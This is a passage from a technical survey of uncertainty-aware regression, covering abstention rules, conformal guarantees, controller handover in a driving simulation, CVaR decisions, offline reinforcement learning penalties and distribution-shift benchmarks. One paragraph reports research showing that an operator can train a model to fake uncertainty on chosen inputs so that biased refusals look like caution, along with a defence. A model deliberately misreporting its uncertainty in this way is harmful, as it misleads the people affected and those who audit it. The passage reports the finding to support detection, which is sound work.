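| Ice, with plenty of data | 10 | 0.03 | 10.03 | 13 | Abstain | Answer |

Calling the expert when the road is icy wastes the fee, because the expert cannot predict the noise either. If the expert has information that the model lacks, such as a view of the road surface, the expert can predict some of that noise, and the total uncertainty matters again. Whether to collect more training data depends on the epistemic part, since more data of the same kind cannot reduce noise.

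A rule based on epistemic uncertainty needs an estimate of it, and such estimates were often inaccurate in the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues. A designer who can justify a fixed penalty for abstaining can avoid this problem by setting a threshold on the total variance instead. But a model trained without data from gravel may also underestimate its total variance there, so the designer still needs to detect where training data are missing.

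### Interval width and learned gates

Many systems abstain when a prediction interval is too wide. For a network with one Gaussian output, this is the variance rule, because the width of a 95% interval is 3.92σ. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, tested how well width detects two different failures on 18 tabular datasets. Their network outputs a lower bound L, an upper bound U and a number v between 0 and 1 that places the point estimate between the bounds:

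point estimate = v × U + (1 − v) × L

If the interval contains the true value, the error of the point estimate cannot exceed the interval's width, so width is a good warning of large point errors. Among inputs whose interval contained the true value, width separated larger errors from smaller ones with a median AUROC of 0.72. But for detecting intervals that missed the true value, its AUROC was 0.38, worse than guessing. Wider intervals missed less often, so rejecting them tends to remove the inputs where the interval was right.

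Rubi and Katz instead trained two gates along with the predictor, extending the method of *SelectiveNet*. One gate learns from the interval loss and the other from the error of the point estimate, and the system answers only if both accept the input. During training, each gate's output weights the loss on each example, and a penalty applies if the gate accepts less than its target share of inputs. Extra outputs train on every input so the shared layers also learn from inputs the gates reject. Rubi and Katz discard these outputs after training.

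They scored the intervals with the Winkler score, which adds the width to a penalty for misses. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the interval missed. An interval from 0 to 10 scores 10 if it contains the true value and 90 if the true value is 12.

At an acceptance rate of about 70%, the learned gate had a better Winkler score than the width rule on all 18 datasets. The intervals it accepted were typically 9% wider than those the width rule accepted, but they missed the true value 5.4% of the time instead of 11.3%. Across acceptance rates, the gate closed a median of 87% of the gap between the width rule and an oracle.

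These failures come from the particular intervals, and width need not behave this way for a better model. If every interval contained 95% of the outcomes at its own input, every input would have the same 5% chance of a miss, and width or any other score would have an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting misses. Width's AUROC of 0.38 means that narrow intervals tended to miss more often than wide ones, and the interval gate's 0.79 means that it learned where misses were more likely. With better calibration at individual inputs, the gate would have smaller differences in miss rate to learn.

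The test may also favour the gate. The loss gives little weight to inputs that the gate rejects, so training does less to improve their intervals, and the width rule had to rank those same intervals.

Rubi and Katz trained ensembles of five interval networks and ranked inputs by the variance of the members' point estimates. On 18 of 20 datasets, including two image datasets, ranking by this variance reduced the error of the point estimate less than ranking by the ensemble's interval width. This fits the argument above that a rule for limiting total error should account for the noise.

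The learned gates have several limits:

- **No guaranteed interval coverage.** On the wine data, only 81% of the accepted 95% intervals contained the true value. The width rule did worse, at 70%.
- **Small gains on some tasks.** The gain was larger where the noise varied more between inputs. When predicting age from photographs of faces, the gate closed only 8% of the gap to the oracle.
- **Weaker point estimates on some tasks.** Compared with the regression version of SelectiveNet, which gives no intervals, the method had a lower selective error on 14 of the 18 tabular datasets. But on the face photographs it had an average error of 7.59 years against 6.29, at acceptance rates between 70% and 80%.
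- **Cost.** Each target acceptance rate needs its own trained model. When the models answered every input, their error was a median of 4.4% higher than that of a model trained without gates.

A gate can also work without access to the predictor's internal layers. Inácio and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how a forecast's error would rank among errors on the same time series. Its inputs were features of the most recent values, such as trend and variability, so it could reject a case before the forecasting model ran. Within the original datasets, the predicted and actual ranks had correlations of 0.71 to 0.90, and the method usually ranked errors better than interval width did. Its accuracy dropped on new collections of time series, but training on 30% of the new cases recovered much of the loss.

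### Guarantees on the accepted inputs

A threshold that gives a selective risk of 2 on one test set may give 3 in use. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced a way to set the threshold so that a classifier's error rate on accepted inputs stays below a chosen level with high confidence. It left the extension to regression open. Rubi and Katz mention a 2020 regression method by Jiang and colleagues that has a risk guarantee and thresholds a blend of variances.

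Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give guarantees that hold at any sample size for any loss between 0 and 1. They need only held-out labelled cases that are exchangeable with the new inputs. Their simplest rule accepts a new input with score s if

(1 + sum of the losses L_i of held-out cases with s_i ≤ s) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of held-out cases and α is the target. The 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new input.

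Suppose there are 19 held-out cases and the target is 0.1. The rule then accepts a new input only if the losses of the held-out cases ranked below it add up to at most 1. If the 12 lowest-scoring cases have losses totaling 0.9 and the thirteenth has a loss of 0.3, the rule accepts an input that ranks just above the twelfth case, since (0.9 + 1)/20 = 0.095. It rejects one that ranks just above the thirteenth, since (1.2 + 1)/20 = 0.11.

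This rule limits the average loss over all inputs, counting the loss on each rejected input as zero. The selective risk can be higher than this limit. If the rule accepts a quarter of the inputs, a bound of 0.1 allows an average loss of 0.4 on the accepted ones. The bound suits a hospital that must keep the total error of its predictions under a fixed limit, but not a doctor who wants each accepted prediction to be reliable.

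For the second purpose, Bai and Jin bound the expected average loss on the accepted inputs in a batch of m by a target α. Their method uses the held-out losses to compute an e-value for each input. This is a nonnegative number E whose product with the unknown loss L averages at most 1, so a large E is evidence that the loss is small. The method finds the largest k for which k inputs have E ≥ m/(αk), and accepts those inputs. For example, with a batch of 100 inputs and a target of 0.1, accepting 40 requires each to have an E of at least 25.

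For each accepted input, Eαk/m is at least 1, so its loss is at most LEαk/m. Summing these bounds and dividing by k gives at most α/m times the sum of LE over the batch. Each LE has expected value at most 1, so the expected result is at most α.

Both guarantees hold even when the score is poor, but a poor score makes the system abstain more often. If all accepted inputs are equally valuable, the best score for large samples ranks inputs by their expected loss given x. For squared error, the expected loss is the variance plus any squared error in the mean, which agrees with the variance rule. If some answers are worth more than others, the best rule compares the expected loss with the value of an answer.

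Squared error has no upper limit, so a designer has to cap it before using these methods. With a cap of 100 m² and a target of 1 m², the simpler rule needs at least 99 held-out cases before it can accept anything. The guarantee covers only the capped loss, so a squared error of 1,000 m² counts as 100 m².

Conformal intervals need a similar correction after abstention, because intervals calibrated to cover 90% of all cases may cover fewer than 90% of the accepted ones. Recalibrating on the accepted held-out cases does not always restore 90% coverage. If the acceptance threshold was chosen using the held-out cases but not the new input, the new input may no longer be exchangeable with the held-out cases that were accepted.

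Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, solve this by computing the threshold from all n + 1 inputs, including the new one. Swapping any two inputs then leaves the threshold unchanged, so the accepted cases remain exchangeable and the usual conformal rule applies to them. With a target risk of 5%, the method needs at least 19 accepted held-out cases. It also has to recompute the threshold for every new input. They offer a version that needs less computation because it reuses one threshold, but its guarantee is of a slightly weaker type. They developed and tested the method for classification, but the exchangeability argument does not depend on what kind of value y is.

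Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can also abuse abstention by training a model to report false uncertainty for chosen inputs while keeping high accuracy. A lender could use this to turn away certain applicants and present the refusals as caution. Rabanser's defence checks the model's calibration on reference data and uses cryptographic proofs to show that the operator ran the model as claimed.

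### Handing over control on a highway

Choi and colleagues tested abstention in a control loop, where a virtual car switched from a learned controller to a cautious rule-based one. The test used 45 minutes of recorded traffic on US Highway 101. The car started in the third lane of one section of the highway and had to reach the next section. Hitting another car or leaving the road counted as a collision.

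The researchers trained the networks on driving demonstrations that an automatic method generated from random starting positions and traffic layouts, after removing any that ended in a collision. The networks received seven numbers: the distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in three lanes, and the car's offset from its lane. They predicted a desired heading, and the car drove at a fixed 90 km/h. The safe controller kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed to the cars in front and behind.

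The main system was a mixture network with ten components. It handed over control when the logarithm of the between-component variance exceeded −2. Choi and colleagues also tried the within-component variance as the switch. They compared these systems with the same kind of network without a variance switch, a single-Gaussian network, a network trained on squared error, and the safe controller alone. They ran the test with all the recorded cars and again with 70% of them:

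| Controller | Collisions, all cars | Time (s) | Lane changes | Collisions, 70% of cars | Time (s) | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, switch on between-component variance | 0% | 15.83 | 1.62 | 0% | 15.54 | 2.52 |
| Mixture, switch on within-component variance | 0% | 17.47 | 0.09 | 1.16% | 18.26 | 0.04 |
| Mixture, no variance switch | 7.55% | 16.40 | 1.67 | 3.49% | 15.60 | 2.05 |
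| Single Gaussian | 15.09% | 17.22 | 1.38 | 25.58% | 16.19 | 2.42 |
| Squared-error regression | 28.30% | 17.42 | 2.05 | 41.86% | 17.79 | 2.52 |
| Safe controller alone | 0% | 18.46 | 0.00 | 1.16% | 20.71 | 0.00 |

In heavy traffic, replacing squared-error regression with a mixture lowered the collision rate from 28.30% to 7.55%, and adding the between-component switch lowered it to 0%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the form of the output distribution. The system with the switch was also the fastest in both tests, so it did not avoid collisions simply by always driving cautiously.

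Choi and colleagues do not state the number of runs, but it was probably small, since the percentages fit 53 runs in the first test and 86 in the second. The mixture without a switch would then have had four collisions in the first test and three in the second. Even with zero collisions in 53 runs, the true collision rate could still be about 5%. If the runs were independent and the switch made no difference, all seven collisions would happen in the runs without it in about one of every 140 experiments.

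Choi and colleagues tuned the switching threshold by hand and don't say whether they used separate scenes for this. They suggest using a percentile of the observed variances instead, which would resemble Dombry and Zaoui's procedure.

The systems also differed in a second safety rule, which switched from the learned controller to the safe one when the car ahead was closer than 1.5 m for the main system and 2.5 m for the others. The larger threshold should have helped the other systems avoid collisions, since Choi and colleagues found that reducing it to 1 m raised their collision rates. But it may also have slowed them down by using the safe controller more often, so the comparison of times is less reliable than the comparison of collisions.

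The results do not show that the between-component variance is the better measure of uncertainty. The system that used the within-component variance to decide when to switch controllers made almost no lane changes and took nearly as long as the safe controller, which suggests that it handed control to the safe controller most of the time. A different threshold might have fixed this. A fair comparison would set the two thresholds to give the same acceptance rate, but Choi and colleagues do not report acceptance rates.

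The main problem with using between-component variance as a switch is that it is high when two different actions are both safe. The experiment may also have avoided this problem. The network predicts the cosine and sine of the heading, so two equally likely headings at an angle θ to the left and right give a between-component variance of sin²θ. If the logarithm is natural, the threshold corresponds to a variance of 0.135, which requires θ to be about 22°. Headings of 5° to either side give only 0.008. In all the runs with learned controllers that switched rarely, the cars deviated from the lane direction by between 2° and 5° on average, so an ordinary choice between two lanes probably did not trigger the switch.

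The safe controller in Choi and colleagues' 2017 preprint drives 5 m/s slower than the car ahead when the gap is under 3 m, while the one in the published paper drives at 80% of that car's speed when the gap is under 5 m. The driving results are the same in both papers, so it is unclear which controller produced them.

The fallback also carried some risk, since the safe controller alone had a collision rate of 1.16% in lighter traffic. The risk of abstaining therefore depends on the situation, so a system should compare the current expected loss of both controllers before handing over control.

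## Choosing an action when large losses matter

A system that compares the expected losses of two controllers uses a predicted distribution to choose an action. The same calculation works for any set of actions, such as steering angles or drug doses, and the set can include abstaining, with its own loss. Applications differ in how much weight the choice should give to rare, large losses.

### Four rules for a Gaussian mixture

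The basic rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If L(a, y) is the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y, the rule minimises

∫ L(a, y) p(y | x) dy

For a mixture, the expected loss is the weighted average of the expected losses under each component. If the loss is squared error, the best action is the mixture's mean.

When too little costs more than too much, the best action is a quantile. Suppose a hospital orders blood for the next day, and each missing unit costs c_u while each unused unit costs c_o. One extra unit is wasted with probability F(a) and needed with probability 1 − F(a), so the best order satisfies

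F(a) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If a missing unit costs nine times as much as an unused one, the hospital should order the 90% quantile of demand. Suppose demand is Gaussian with a mean of 100 units on 80% of days and 160 on the other 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. Bisection on the cumulative distribution function gives an order of 160 units. A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance gives 145, and with that order the hospital would run short on 19% of days instead of 10%.

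Another rule, called a chance constraint, limits the probability of a bad event. Among the actions whose payoff falls below a limit t with probability at most δ, it picks the one with the highest average payoff. For a mixture, that probability is F(t), the mixture's cumulative distribution function at t. The rule ignores how far below t the payoff falls.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures that shortfall. For payoffs, it is the average over the worst fraction α of cases, for example the worst 5%. Let q be the quantile that cuts off this fraction, again found by bisection. With z_k = (q − μ_k)/σ_k,

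CVaR = (1/α) Σ α_k [ μ_k Φ(z_k) − σ_k φ(z_k) ]

where α_k is a component's weight and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. *Modeling, Prediction and Risk Management of Distribution System Voltages* (2024) uses the upper-tail version of this formula for voltages in a power grid, where the danger is a value that is too high.

CVaR is also the largest value, over all thresholds t, of

t − E[max(t − Y, 0)]/α

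and the best t is the quantile q. *Risk-Aware Non-Myopic Motion Planner for Large-Scale Robotic Swarm Using CVaR Constraints* (2024) proves the equivalent statement for losses. An optimiser can therefore adjust the action and the threshold together instead of solving for the quantile at every step.

### A choice between two actions

Action A's reward is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Action B's reward has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 with probability 0.95, and mean −10 and standard deviation 1 with probability 0.05. The last column shows the distribution that a network with a single Gaussian output would learn for B, which has mean 1.4 and standard deviation 2.67.

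| | A | B, mixture | B, single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5% quantile | 0.2 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| Probability of a payoff below −5 | About 0 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.0 | −10.0 | −4.1 |

B has the higher mean, but A has the better CVaR. The single Gaussian also ranks A ahead on CVaR, but it understates B's losses in the worst cases by more than half, so a designer who tolerates a worst-5% average of −5 would wrongly accept B. Under a chance constraint that allows a payoff below −5 at most 1% of the time, B fails if the mixture is used but passes if the Gaussian is used, and would then be chosen for its higher mean.

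B's 5% quantile, −2.1, lies in the gap between the two components, where payoffs almost never occur. The quantile is also sensitive to the accident probability, falling from 0.8 at 4% to −9.0 at 6%, while the CVaR falls only from −7.9 to −10.3. A small error in a learned component weight can therefore reverse a decision based on the quantile.

The cautious action, A, is not always better. Over 1,000 independent rounds, B's total payoff would be about 1,400 and A's about 1,000, and B's would almost certainly be higher. A is the better choice if a single payoff of −10 ends the game.

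All of these rules fail if the training data contain no accidents. With 20 recorded outcomes of B, the chance that none is an accident is 36%. A network trained on accident-free data would predict a worst-5% average of about 0.97 for B, so CVaR would favour B. An ensemble helps if its members disagree. If one of five networks has learned the accident component, the averaged mixture gives it a weight of 1%, the worst-5% average falls to about −1.3, and CVaR favours A again. This calculation does not separate randomness in the outcomes from uncertainty due to limited data, because the averaged distribution includes both.

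A designer can also deliberately collect the accidents that ordinary data lacks. In *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained a car-following network to predict two Gaussians over pedal actions. It learned the safe one from ordinary driving and the unsafe one from the last second before each of more than 11,000 simulated collisions. An extra loss term pushed the safe distribution away from the unsafe one. Against new simulated drivers trained to provoke crashes, the network had no collisions, compared with 51 without the extra term and 63 for a network trained only on ordinary driving.

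### Separate penalties for noise and ignorance

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule that maps each state of a system to an action, to collect as much reward or as little cost as possible over many steps. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, train a policy inside a learned simulator and penalise the two kinds of uncertainty separately. With total cost C, cost c_t at step t and network weights W, they minimise

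E[C] + Σ_t √( β² Var_W(E[c_t | W]) + γ² E_W[Var(c_t | W)] )

In this criterion, β is the weight on the epistemic variance and γ is the weight on the noise variance. To estimate the two variances, a program draws several sets of network weights from a Bayesian neural network and simulates many runs with each set held fixed. It then splits the variance of the costs as it would for an ensemble. If β and γ are equal, the criterion penalises the total standard deviation at each step.

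Suppose one policy has an expected cost of 10, an epistemic variance of 9 and a noise variance of 1, and another has an expected cost of 11, an epistemic variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9. With β = γ = 1, their scores over one step are 13.2 and 14.2, so the first policy is the better choice. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the scores are 13 and 12, so the second is better.

The more times a policy will run, the more its epistemic variance matters relative to its noise variance. Noise averages out over many runs, but an error in the simulator affects every run in the same way. The variance of the average cost over n runs is therefore the epistemic variance plus the noise variance divided by n. If one policy has an epistemic variance of 9 and a noise variance of 1, and a second policy has the reverse, this variance is 10 for both over a single run. Over 100 runs, it is 9.01 for the first and 1.09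 for the second. An operator of a machine that runs all day may care mainly about epistemic uncertainty, while a patient who receives a treatment once has reason to care about both.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulated systems, using only data recorded under an existing controller. They measured each policy's true average cost and its model bias, the squared gap between the costs the learned simulator predicted and the true ones. On an industrial benchmark, the policy that ignored risk had a high cost and a high bias. In one example, its predicted and actual costs diverged after 20 steps, whereas a policy with β = 4 and γ = 0 had a lower actual cost that was close to its predicted cost. Larger values of β reduced the bias further but raised the average cost. The best trade-off came with γ = 0, and penalising noise made the results worse.

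On a wind turbine simulator, γ = 7.5 gave the best trade-off. Depeweg and colleagues explain that turbulence strongly affects cost in the noisy states, so avoiding those states helps. The experiments support separate weights, but the researchers found the best γ by running the policies on the true system, which a designer with only recorded data cannot do.

The criterion also treats good and bad surprises alike, because it uses standard deviations. An action that returns about 0.8 with probability 0.95 and about 12.8 with probability 0.05 has the same mean and variance as B if the scatter is the same, although its rare event is a large gain. Another weakness is that the criterion depends on an accurate split of the uncertainty. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that this type of network, trained with a common approximation,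 can reconstruct its training data well and still split the uncertainty wrongly.

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts, for each action, the whole distribution of the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. It trains the network so that the return from the current state has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. A designer can then rank actions by CVaR. But the spread of this distribution reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. A network trained on 20 accident-free outcomes of B would predict a narrow, reassuring distribution. Estimating the uncertainty due to limited data would still require several such networks.

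### Planning with an ensemble of simulators

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) presents PETS, a method that uses density-regression networks as a simulator.

1. Train five networks, each on a random resample of the recorded steps. Each network predicts a Gaussian over the next state, given the current state and action.
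2. For each candidate sequence of actions, start 20 simulated copies of the current state and assign each copy to a network.
3. At each step, draw the copy's next state from its network's Gaussian.
4. Average the total reward over the copies, and search for sequences with a higher average.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again.

PETS ranks actions by their average predicted reward across 20 simulated copies, which are divided among five networks. If each copy keeps the same network throughout, a program can split the spread of the copies into noise and epistemic uncertainty, but PETS penalises neither. When only one network predicts a high reward for an action, the lower predictions of the other four reduce the average. A CVaR rule that scored actions by the average of their worst 5% of outcomes would depend on a single copy out of the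 20.

On four simulated control tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the eventual performance of a standard method that learns without a model of the environment. For a simulated running robot, it needed 125 times less data than that method. Ensembles of Gaussian networks did best on every task except balancing a pole. A single Gaussian network and an ensemble of ordinary networks did nearly as well, and a single ordinary network did worst. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance is arbitrary for inputs outside the training data and can disrupt planning.

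### Optimisation finds the model's errors

Searching over actions makes prediction errors more harmful. Suppose 100 actions all have a true payoff of 0, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one is about 2.5, so a planner that picks that action overestimates its payoff by about 2.5. Searching over more actions makes the overestimate larger. Developers face the same problem when they optimise a language model against a learned reward.

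The danger is greatest in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns only from recorded data and cannot try an action to correct a mistake. MOPO, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracts a penalty from every simulated reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action, and u is an estimate of the simulator's error. Suppose u is at least as large as the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and the value of any state has a known bound. A suitable λ then makes the penalised total no higher than the true one. A policy that scores well after the penalty must do at least that well in reality. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is at worst slightly worse than the one that produced the data, if the simulator is accurate on that policy's own actions.

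Their program has no such u and instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. Later papers, including the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describe MOPO's penalty as disagreement between the networks, but the formula does not compare their means. In the earlier braking example, the three networks predicted variances of 3, 4 and 5 on both wet asphalt and gravel. The MOPO penalty would be √5, or about 2.2, on both surfaces, although the means disagreed strongly only on gravel.

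MOPO still beat the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets of simulated walking and running. Its average score was 36.7 against 23.5, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. The exception was a one-legged hopper, where MOPO scored 23.7 and imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9. MOPO also used recordings of a simulated cheetah running to learn to make it jump, and scored more than twice as high as the best recorded run.

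### What later work found about the penalties

The penalties seem to do more than correct simulator errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned simulator with the true one. With no simulator errors left, the penalties became zero, and the methods failed on most tasks.

Sims and colleagues traced the failure to short simulations. Programs stop each simulated run after a few steps to keep errors from building up, so the runs reach some states only at the last step. The programs use their estimates of future reward from these states to train their estimates for earlier states, but never correct the last-step estimates themselves. The policy then learns to reach the states with the most inflated estimates. Model error cannot explain how large the estimates became, because simulated rewards would have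 had to be around 100 million and they stayed below 10. They conclude that the penalties had mainly been suppressing this fault by accident.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the penalty altogether. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks, picks one for each simulated run, and rewards the policy for doing well on average over all of them. It uses the disagreement between the networks' means only to stop a run that leaves familiar territory, and many runs last hundreds of steps. Ni and colleagues then added a penalty based on that disagreement, with these average scores:

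| Tasks | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, narrower data, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Small penalties made little difference on the first group but badly hurt performance in the mazes. Penalties still helped some individual tasks a great deal, raising the score on one hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8.

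Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, so the comparison favours it. They tuned by running policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but would be unacceptable with patients or cars. On all four benchmarks, the best competing cautious method that used a simulator averaged higher than NEUBAY, by between 3.5 and 36 points. The results show that a penalty is not always necessary, but they don't show that caution is a mistake.

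Average reward is also the wrong measure when large losses matter. Ni and colleagues illustrate the case for NEUBAY with two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the data contain no record of the other. An agent heavily penalised for uncertainty never plays the unknown machine, while NEUBAY's approach tries it briefly and then keeps playing the better one. A bad trial here loses only a few payouts, but trying the unknown machine would be dangerous if it could cause an accident like B's.

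Other recent work keeps the penalty and tries to tune it better. *UNIQ* (2026) rescales the disagreement with conformal calibration, because its typical size differs from task to task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them according to the state once the system is running. Tuning is still needed in medical simulations too. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert decisions already in its data.

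### Which calibration a decision needs

All of these rules act on a forecast as if it were true. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that this is justified for anyone maximising an average payoff if the forecast is fully calibrated, even if it is far from the best possible forecast. A forecast is fully calibrated if the outcomes average v whenever it predicts v. This is very hard to achieve with many possible outcomes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) states that the data needed to calibrate an existing forecaster without harming its accuracy grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

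Decision calibration is a much weaker condition than full calibration, but it is enough to justify acting on a forecast. It requires that, for each action, the average forecast equals the average outcome over the cases where the forecast makes that action look best. A choice between three actions therefore requires only three checks. When they hold, acting on the forecast provably gives the best worst-case payoff of any rule that uses only the forecast.

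Suppose running a machine pays 1 if it works and −9 if it fails, and stopping it pays 0. Running is worthwhile if the failure probability is below 10%. When the operator runs it, the forecast failure probability is 5% half the time and 9% the other half, but the true rates are 14% and 0%, respectively. The forecasts and the true rates both average 7%, so the average payoff is 0.3, as forecast. An operator who knew the true rates would stop at a forecast of 5% and run at 9%, for an average of 0.5. But if the true rates were swapped, they would still average 7%, and that rule would lose 0.2 on average. Following the forecast averages 0.3 in both cases, so it is the safer choice without more information.

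If the forecaster is not decision-calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues find the worst outcomes consistent with its known properties and choose the action that does best against them. They tested this cautious rule on bicycle rentals and house prices, with three levels of staffing or investment to choose from. On ordinary test data, it earned 2% and 4% less than following the forecast. When they shifted the outcomes to hurt the forecast-following rule as much as possible, the cautious rule earned 5% and 7% more.

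The theorem assumes a decision-maker who cares only about the average payoff, so it does not directly cover CVaR. But in the threshold formula, t − max(t − Y, 0)/α is an ordinary payoff for any fixed t, and CVaR is its average at the t that makes that average largest. If the forecast gives probabilities for bins of outcomes, and the system chooses from a finite list of action and threshold pairs, the CVaR rule becomes a rule that picks the pair with the highest average payoff. The forecast then has to be calibrated over the cases where each pair is chosen.

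Researchers increasingly measure calibration error by how much it worsens decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the calibration decision loss, the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the forecast. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) adds that a measure is useful only if it can also be estimated from a small sample.

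Optimisation tends to favour actions whose payoffs are overestimated. Decision calibration also addresses this problem, because it checks the forecast on the cases where the system would choose each action. A forecast can be calibrated over all actions and still be too optimistic about the ones the planner picks. To detect this, a designer can group held-out cases by the chosen action and compare forecast payoffs with real ones. In offline reinforcement learning, this comparison is often impossible because the recordings contain no outcomes for actions that nobody took.

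## Testing on inputs unlike the training data

A planner that tries new actions will often reach inputs unlike the network's training data, and slower changes, such as a new season or an ageing machine, can have the same effect. Such distribution shift is hard for a density-regression network because no term in the loss constrains the predicted variance, or the means of a mixture's components, away from the training points.

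Chua and colleagues found that the variance their simulators predicted at unfamiliar states sometimes collapsed to zero or grew toward infinity. They kept it between the lowest and highest values found in training. This prevents absurd outputs, but a single network can then never predict more noise on an unfamiliar input than on its noisiest training example. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) describes a less visible failure. A network learned y = x sin(x), with noise that grew with x, from inputs between 0 and 10. Its predicted mean was almost perfect in that range. Outside it, the mean was poor, but the predicted variance did not grow.

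### New inputs and new relations

The joint density p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) can change through either factor. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes an engineering example of each.

Suppose an engineer approves a concrete mix for its long-term strength using tests on specimens at most 28 days old. This is covariate shift, because older concrete is a new input but the relation between age and strength stays the same. Concept shift can occur when a cheap air-quality sensor, calibrated against a reference instrument until the end of November, stays in use through the winter. At most 1.6% of the winter cases fall outside the earlier range on any one input, but winter conditions and the sensor's ageing change the carbon monoxide level that a given reading stands for. Checking only the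 inputs can't detect this change.

The type of shift depends on which inputs the designer included. If the date were an input to the sensor's model, every winter case would have a date that did not appear in the training data.

Training data alone cannot guarantee that an interval contains the strength of the old concrete. Two materials could have the same strength up to 28 days and then diverge. A method trained on the early data returns the same interval for both, and any finite interval misses at least one of them if their later strengths are far enough apart.

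### Seven datasets and three degrees of shift

In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, each at three degrees of shift. The lowest degree is an ordinary random split. For the soft shift, a row enters the training set with a probability that falls along one physical variable, from 82% at one standard deviation below the mean to 18% at one above. The remaining rows form the test set, so training and test data overlap but the test set leans toward high values. The hard shift tests on a regime with little or no presence in the training data:

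| Dataset | Prediction | Training data | Hard-shift test data | Growth in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6 times |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing ratio up to 25% | 40% | 5.6 times |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70 times |
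| Naval | Compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Turbofan | Remaining engine life | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 times |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 times |

On the first five datasets, the methods have to extrapolate. On the last two, the training and test inputs overlap, but the relation between input and output changes. The soft shift on these two isn't a pure covariate shift either, because the split depends on the fault type or the date, which are not inputs.

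Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training data only and repeated each run with five random seeds. All the intervals aim to cover 95% of outcomes. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with widths as a multiple of the target's full range:

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
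| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five Gaussian networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees with a Gaussian output | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
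| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, answered points only | 0.36 |

On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under hard shift, the interval coverage of the 11 methods that always make a prediction fell to between 40% and 75%.

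The ranking of the methods also became unstable. No method had the best Winkler score, which combines interval width and misses, on more than two datasets. A statistical test showed no systematic difference in rank (p = 0.63), but with only seven datasets it had little power and could have missed a modest difference.

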